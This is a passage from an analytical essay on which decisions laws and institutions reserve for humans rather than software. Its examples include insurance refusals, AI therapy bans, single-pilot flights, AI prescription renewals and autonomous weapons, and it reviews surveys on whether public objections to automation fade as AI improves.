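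As at the benefits office, wrong refusals usually do more harm than wrong approvals, and they save the insurer money. Letting software approve the easy cases can also leave doctors more time for the hard ones. Suppose an insurer has 50 hours of doctors' time for 1,000 requests, or 3 minutes each. If software approves 850 of them, the doctors have 20 minutes for each of the other 150.

The boundary between approval and denial is clear when an insurer answers yes or no, but less clear when it pays for 10 of 20 physiotherapy sessions or keeps asking for more documents. California's lawmakers anticipated such cases, so their law also covers delays and modifications.

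The main danger is that people review decisions in name only. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and described the program as a way to pay doctors faster. If the figures are right, patients gained almost nothing from having a doctor decide each refusal. Arizona's law is stricter than most on this point because it requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. A state could enforce this by checking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the software.

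These laws also leave out many patients. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in plans the employer funds itself, and federal law largely bars states from regulating those plans.

The ban on automated refusals applies however accurate the software becomes, but the reason for it doesn't extend that far. The ban is meant to protect patients from wrong refusals. If software wrongly refused one patient in a million and doctors wrongly refused one in a hundred, the ban would increase the number of wrong refusals.

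### Therapy

In August 2025 Illinois reserved the therapeutic relationship for people. Under its law on AI in psychotherapy, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as analysing anonymised records. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients, detect patients' emotions, or make treatment plans without a professional's review. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Weizenbaum had named psychiatry as one of the fields where computers should not be used.

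A rule about relationships avoids some of the problems with rules about decisions. A therapy conversation contains hundreds of small choices about what to ask and when to stay silent, and nobody could sort them into significant and insignificant ones. The Illinois law doesn't require this sorting because it covers the conversation as a whole.

It is hard to decide which conversations count as therapy. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. A company can therefore call its chatbot a wellness companion, and a grieving man can confide in a general-purpose assistant that nobody advertises as a therapist. He may get the same replies either way. Nominal review is harder to arrange, at least for the conversation itself, because a therapist who signs a transcript afterwards hasn't conducted the session.

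As written, the ban would apply however much chatbots improved. But when the state announced it, the official responsible for enforcement complained of programs that pull information from across the internet and harm patients. That objection is about how well chatbots perform, so it doesn't explain why a chatbot that helped patients more than therapists do should remain illegal. Someone who wants to keep the law in that case has to argue that therapy is valuable partly because another person is listening.

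### Equal safety

Airlines and manufacturers have asked to fly with fewer pilots. One proposal would leave a single pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats this as a question of evidence. It commissioned a study from a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study concluded in 2025 that there was not enough evidence to show that, with today's cockpits, the arrangement is as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

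The study identified practical risks in leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise. That pilot might fall ill or doze off, would have nobody to catch a mistake, and would sometimes need the toilet. The other pilot may take a while to think clearly after waking. EASA put its rules for single-pilot cruise on hold and turned to "smart" cockpits, which might first make two-pilot flights safer.

This is explicitly a performance criterion, so a good enough cockpit would meet it. Airlines can't evade it with a token reviewer, because they need the regulator's permission before they change the crew. Its weakness is that it's hard to prove a new arrangement meets it. The recent rate is roughly one fatal accident in every 5 million flights, so it would take about 15 million flights without one to show with 95% confidence that the new arrangement was no worse. Regulators therefore have to rely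 on simulators and on analysing one hazard at a time, and two careful regulators could weigh that evidence differently.

Utah went the other way in January 2026, when it let a company called Doctronic use an AI program to renew prescriptions without a doctor, under a state scheme that relaxes rules for companies testing AI. According to Politico, the trial covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The program asks patients about their health and sends doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the program works alone, and the company has taken out malpractice insurance that covers the program.

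Doctronic gave Utah a comparison in which the program's treatment plans matched doctors' in all but four of 500 urgent care cases (99.2%). Urgent care is different work from renewing prescriptions, and the match rate doesn't measure harm. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors is probably below 1.2%. Utah accepted far weaker evidence than EASA demands. It can defend this by arguing that a bad renewal harms one patient, that doctors can step in, and that some people stop taking their medicine because they can't get an appointment.

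The trial also shows a limit of the American rule that reserves refusals for people, which makes sense only where a mistaken refusal does more harm than a mistaken approval. Doctronic's program can approve a prescription by itself but must pass the cases it doesn't approve to a person, as an insurer's software must in California. With a prescription, though, approval may be the harmful decision, for instance if the patient's kidneys have worsened since the last one.

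### One refusal under six rules

Suppose the benefits office had to follow each of these criteria in turn. It wants its program to refuse two claimants, one whose savings are over the limit and one who applied late with no good cause that the program could detect. Suppose also that the law lets officials choose whether to accept late claims.

| Criterion | Savings over the limit | Late claim |
|---|---|---|
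| Significant effect | Program, if a law authorises it with safeguards | The same |
| High risk | Program, with oversight if it counts as AI | Program, with oversight |
| Discretion | Program, if a law permits it | Caseworker |
| Adverse outcome | Caseworker | Caseworker |
| Kind of relationship | Program, since this isn't therapy | The same |
| Equal safety | Program, once the office proves it does no more harm | The same |

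Most assessors who used the same criterion would agree on these two claims, but those who used different criteria would disagree. None of the laws includes a reason why its criterion should take priority over the others.

### Lethal force

Killing is a significant, risky, adverse and irreversible act that takes judgment, so almost any of these criteria would seem to reserve it for people. American policy reserves it only loosely. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

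The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, says a commander can exercise this judgment by choosing where, when and why to use the weapon, without controlling it by hand. The weapon can then select its own targets. The word "appropriate" also allows the human share of decisions to shrink as weapons improve. Two officers could in good faith apply the phrase to the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

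Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without producing a binding treaty. The main talks require consensus, so a single government can block a text. In a General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 countries voted to continue working towards an agreement and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. Much of the argument has been about whether to require human "control" or only human "judgment".

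The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and also those designed to attack people. Making a weapon more predictable could remove the reason for the first ban. The second rests largely on the view that a machine should not decide who dies, an objection that would still apply however much the technology improved. The Red Cross would allow some autonomous weapons against military objects, such as incoming missiles, under strict limits.

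In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

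"Always" would make the commitment hold however good the machines become, but "involved" is a weak requirement, which an officer could meet by pressing a button when a screen turns green. Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its boundary is much clearer, because only a few people can make that decision and they don't have to make it hundreds of times a day.

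Companies can set limits too. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained why the company would not let the Pentagon use its AI, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that current systems were "simply not reliable enough" and could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops without safeguards that did not yet exist. He added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

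This objection is about performance, so reliable systems with proper safeguards would meet it. Sparrow would still object to such systems, as would the Red Cross if the weapons attacked people. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A supplier's refusal binds only that supplier, so the Pentagon can look for another company with a different view of what is reliable enough.

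### The strike on Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Accounts of why it happened conflict. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had stressed that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

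None of these accounts describes a machine opening fire by itself. As far as anyone has reported, the forces were following a rule that a human makes the decision, but the rule was not enough to prevent the children's deaths. It may still have prevented other mistakes, and one strike can't show how often it fails.

Speed is one possible reason. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each. Planners may have chosen many of the targets well before the war and checked them more slowly, but then the information had longer to go out of date. An officer who approves a strike from an old record of a building is in the same position as a caseworker who reviews a refusal with only the information the program had. More time would not help the officer unless she could find out that the building was now a school.

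A better machine might have helped here, for example by comparing each target with recent images and stopping if they showed a playground. A military that adopted such a check could keep its rule that a human decides, but it would also have to specify what the human must know. The rule could require her to see the date of the latest image, to have someone compare the site with current lists of schools and hospitals, and to stop the strike if either the date or the comparison was missing. Investigators could check afterwards whether she had done each of these.

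## Do objections fade as machines improve?

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is about performance, so better machines could remove it, while the Red Cross's objection is largely one of principle. If nearly all objections to automation are about performance, the people who want to automate everything will eventually win, because engineers can answer those objections and critics disagree only about when to automate. But if many people would object to even the best machine, some tasks may stay with people for good, unless someone overrules the objectors.

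### A survey of 940 occupations

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two kinds of objection in *Performance or Principle* (2025), a survey of 2,357 American adults. *Drawing the Line*, a seminar talk by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), describes the survey's method. Each person read official descriptions of ten occupations drawn at random from 940 and rated each one, for a total of 23,570 ratings. For each occupation, people first said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist the workers or take over their core tasks completely. They then answered again, imagining an AI that did those tasks better than people and much more cheaply.

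A majority supported full automation in 30.0% of occupations with current AI, and in 58.3% with an imagined, more capable AI. Support for AI as an assistant rose from 94% to nearly 96%, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article republished by SUFE, a Shanghai university. Friis and Riley concluded that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, in a passage quoted in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

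The figures support a weaker claim. At first, 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation, and only about two-fifths of those gained it when people imagined a better and cheaper machine. Support may also have grown in the rest, but it didn't reach half.

Friis and Riley measured moral objections separately, with seven statements about each occupation. One was that the job should stay off-limits to machines however advanced AI became, and another was that the respondent would feel betrayed to discover AI doing it. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, and called automating an occupation morally repugnant if they could be 95% confident that its average was above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations qualified. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the survey, lists the scores at both ends:

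| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges, adjudicators and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Funeral directors and artists are also among the protected 12%. Skill does not explain the list, since biostatisticians train for years but score almost as low as switchboard operators. The judges and therapists on the list were also Weizenbaum's examples. In the United States, administrative law judges also hear appeals over refused benefits, so the public apparently objects to automating at least one part of a benefits office's work.

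### What the 12% leaves out

In about 30% of occupations (the 42% without majority support minus the 12% seen as repugnant), most people did not support even the better machine but did not clearly find it repugnant. SUFE mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers as roles where technical progress alone did not persuade people.

Some of these people may still have been thinking about performance. Someone can accept that a machine runs a reactor better than people on average and still fear a rare meltdown, which the imagined scenario did not rule out. Others may not have believed the scenario. In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon report four experiments on AI that rates people's moral character. Acceptance depended on how good people expected the ratings to be, but those expectations were distorted because people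 see themselves as too unusual for a machine to judge. Good performance might not remove an objection like that, even though the objection is about performance.

The 12% also depends on how many people Friis and Riley asked, which was about 25 per occupation. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 1.75 points, an occupation needs an average of roughly 4.7 to count as repugnant. With 250 raters, 4.2 would be enough. Clergy would qualify either way, but a larger survey would probably move some occupations out of the uncertain middle, in either direction.

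Judging a whole occupation is also crude, because one job includes many kinds of task. A parent may feel very differently about automating a childcare worker's attendance register than about automating the comforting of a crying toddler. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications staff about their own use of AI and found that they accepted it for some tasks but not others. One academic would take the key points for a lecture from AI but not the whole lecture, because the lecture would then no longer be her contribution.

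### What workers want to hand over

SUFE notes that the Harvard survey did not ask people about automating their own jobs. Shao, Zope and colleagues asked workers about this in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 computer-based tasks that they knew from their own work. They rated how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

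The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Workers most often wanted automation to free up time for more valuable work, a reason they gave in 69% of favourable answers. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3. Workers there were often happy to let AI organise their projects but not create the content.

Workers are only slightly keener to hand over tasks that AI does well, which suggests that their objections are not mainly about performance. When Shao and colleagues had 52 AI specialists rate how well AI could do each task, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with what workers wanted (1 would be perfect). Workers were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed (−0.28) or tasks whose automation might put them out of work (−0.22). In 47.5% of tasks, they also wanted more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary. The specialists were rating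 the AI of early 2025, which was much weaker than today's, but better AI would not make a designer enjoy her work any less.

In interviews, 28% of the workers expressed some fear or dislike of using AI at work. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% disliked its lack of human qualities. The fear of losing a job doesn't fit neatly under either performance or principle. Better machines make this fear worse, so it isn't an objection to performance. It also differs from an objection of principle, such as the belief that only a person should hear a confession, because a guaranteed income might remove it. A survey that sorts every objection into these two categories will misclassify some economic worries.

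In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) looked at tedium more closely by having 202 American workers rate 171 tasks on five statements, such as that the task feels pointless or that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers' wish to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale, and the human involvement they thought it needed was 0.22 points lower.

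Whether workers find a task pointless is a sensible guide to what they would be glad to lose, but a poor guide to what is safe to automate. Workers found processing loan applications one of the most pointless tasks, but it matters to the applicant. Ghia and colleagues accept that a task can feel meaningless and still serve a purpose such as accountability. They also cite research finding that the tasks most exposed to AI are often ones workers associate with creativity and agency, so automation may not begin with the work people most want to lose.

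### Why people accept some uses and not others

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) examines what distinguishes the uses of AI that people accept. In the study, 589 American adults saw a selection from 100 examples, from thanking an assistant to letting AI launch nuclear weapons. For each example, they ticked whether it was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

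Together, the five qualities accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, while risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%. Better machines could change the risks and benefits, and better contracts could restore some accountability, but neither would make a romance with a robot seem natural.

Suppose a benefits office improves its program so much that the share of people who call it risky falls from 80% to 40%. Based on the results for uses by organisations, the model would predict acceptability to rise by about 0.7 points. If 60% of people still called the program unnatural, its rating would remain about 1.6 points lower than if nobody did. However, the model compares different uses at one time, so it may not predict what happens when a single use improves.

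The 91.4% also overstates the support for the theory. The same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked whatever sounded bad. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, giving equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and the share fell to 46.6%. People also tended to see little benefit in the uses they called unnatural, so some of what looks like a judgment about benefits may be a moral reaction, or the other way round.

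Surveys don't settle whether objections would fade, because people's answers depend on how the question is asked. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), 197 people judged ten possible uses of AI and completed a sentence saying when they would reverse their verdict. Of their answers, 53.3% mentioned how well the system worked and 42.3% mentioned its effects on society. Hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind, but the sentence invited them to name a condition. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers four uses of AI, a minority of participants were opposed, and most of them said they would stay opposed even if AI proved beneficial.

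Mun and colleagues asked about an AI that decides who is eligible for government programmes. One respondent would have accepted it if it only read and screened applications and left the decisions to people.

### Do views change with experience?

San Francisco is a good place to look, since its residents have lived alongside driverless taxis for years. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) reports that support for the cars rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. Supporters most often gave safe driving as their reason. GrowSF is a campaign group that favours the cars, but a separate newspaper poll also found largely positive views, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*.

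This is what one would expect if most objections were about performance. But familiarity and convenience may also have helped, as may the withdrawal of Cruise's cars, whose accidents had put people off. Few people ever believed that driving should stay human on principle, so the change is little evidence of whether people would come to accept machines as judges or priests.

In Britain, by contrast, people became more worried about several uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024 and repeated questions about six uses from a survey two years earlier. AI had improved greatly in between, yet people saw about as much benefit as before. Concern about using AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%. Only 18% had heard of this use, so most were reacting to a description and perhaps to news about AI in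 general.

Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting (a correlation of 0.22). Experience may win people over, or people who like AI may use it more. Riley himself warns that approval may shrink when automation stops being hypothetical. People who aren't accountants give up nothing by telling a survey that a machine may replace accountants.

### What opinion can settle

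A majority can approve of a practice that is wrong, especially if other people bear the harm. Voters who never expect to claim benefits might accept a harsh benefits program. In the British survey, 39% of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Both groups were also more worried about false accusations. An average of everyone's views gives little weight to minorities, even though they may have more to lose.

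Disapproval can also mislead, as it did over Flint's water pipes. Protecting whatever jobs the public wants to keep human would also favour some workers over others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations in which people resist AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionate numbers of white people and women.

The psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an objection to AI on principle could be reasonable, but asks whether people's actual objection is reasonable. A survey can show how many people think only a human should judge them, but someone still has to examine their reasons.

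People's opinions should count for more where a service works only if people accept it. Suppose a therapy chatbot helps 60% of the patients who stay with it and a therapist helps 50%. If 40 of every 100 patients give up on the chatbot because they don't want to confide in a machine, it helps 36 of them. If only 10 give up on the therapist, she helps 45. The patients' reluctance makes the chatbot less effective, whatever its cause. But that reluctance could fade, and if only 10 gave up on the chatbot, it would help 54.

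A refusal of benefits is different, because it takes effect whether or not the claimant accepts it. Acceptance matters differently in sport. A robot could run 100 metres faster than any athlete, but it wouldn't be doing the athlete's job, because spectators come to see what a person can do.

### What repeated surveys would need to show

A single survey can only ask people to predict their own reactions. To find out whether objections fade, researchers would have to question the same people about the same tasks for years while the machines measurably improved. They would also need to ask separately how well people think the machines perform and what they would prefer. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a good pair of questions, one on whether AI will manage medical treatment as well as doctors in 10 to 20 years and the other on whether the respondent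 would still want a human doctor then.

Suppose 60 people say they want a human doctor because AI is worse. Five years later, 40 of them think AI is just as good. If 30 of those 40 now accept the machine, their objection was probably about performance, as they said. If instead 30 of the 40 still want a human doctor, they either had another reason all along or have found one since. We can't yet tell which kind of objection the other 20 have, because they still think AI is worse.

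The questions also have to cover both kinds of objection. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured moral opposition to autonomous weapons with statements such as the claim that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It acknowledges that such statements are less suited to testing objections that depend on results, and that testing those would require varying the weapon's expected performance, legality and harm to civilians. Researchers should vary job losses in the same way, by describing some machines that replace workers and others that leave workers' incomes unchanged.

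It would also help to compare cities with and without driverless taxis. If opinion of the taxis improved equally in both groups, experience of the cars could not be the main reason.

The benefits office could learn more from what claimants choose than from what the public says. It could offer each claimant a caseworker or the program, with equal waiting times, and tell a random half of them how much harm caseworkers' mistakes and the program's mistakes do. Suppose the program did less harm, and 40% of the uninformed claimants but only 15% of the informed ones asked for a caseworker. Telling people about the program's better performance would then have removed more than half of the demand for a person. The office should ask the informed claimants who still wanted a caseworker why they did. Some may not believe its figures, and others may believe them and still want a person to decide.
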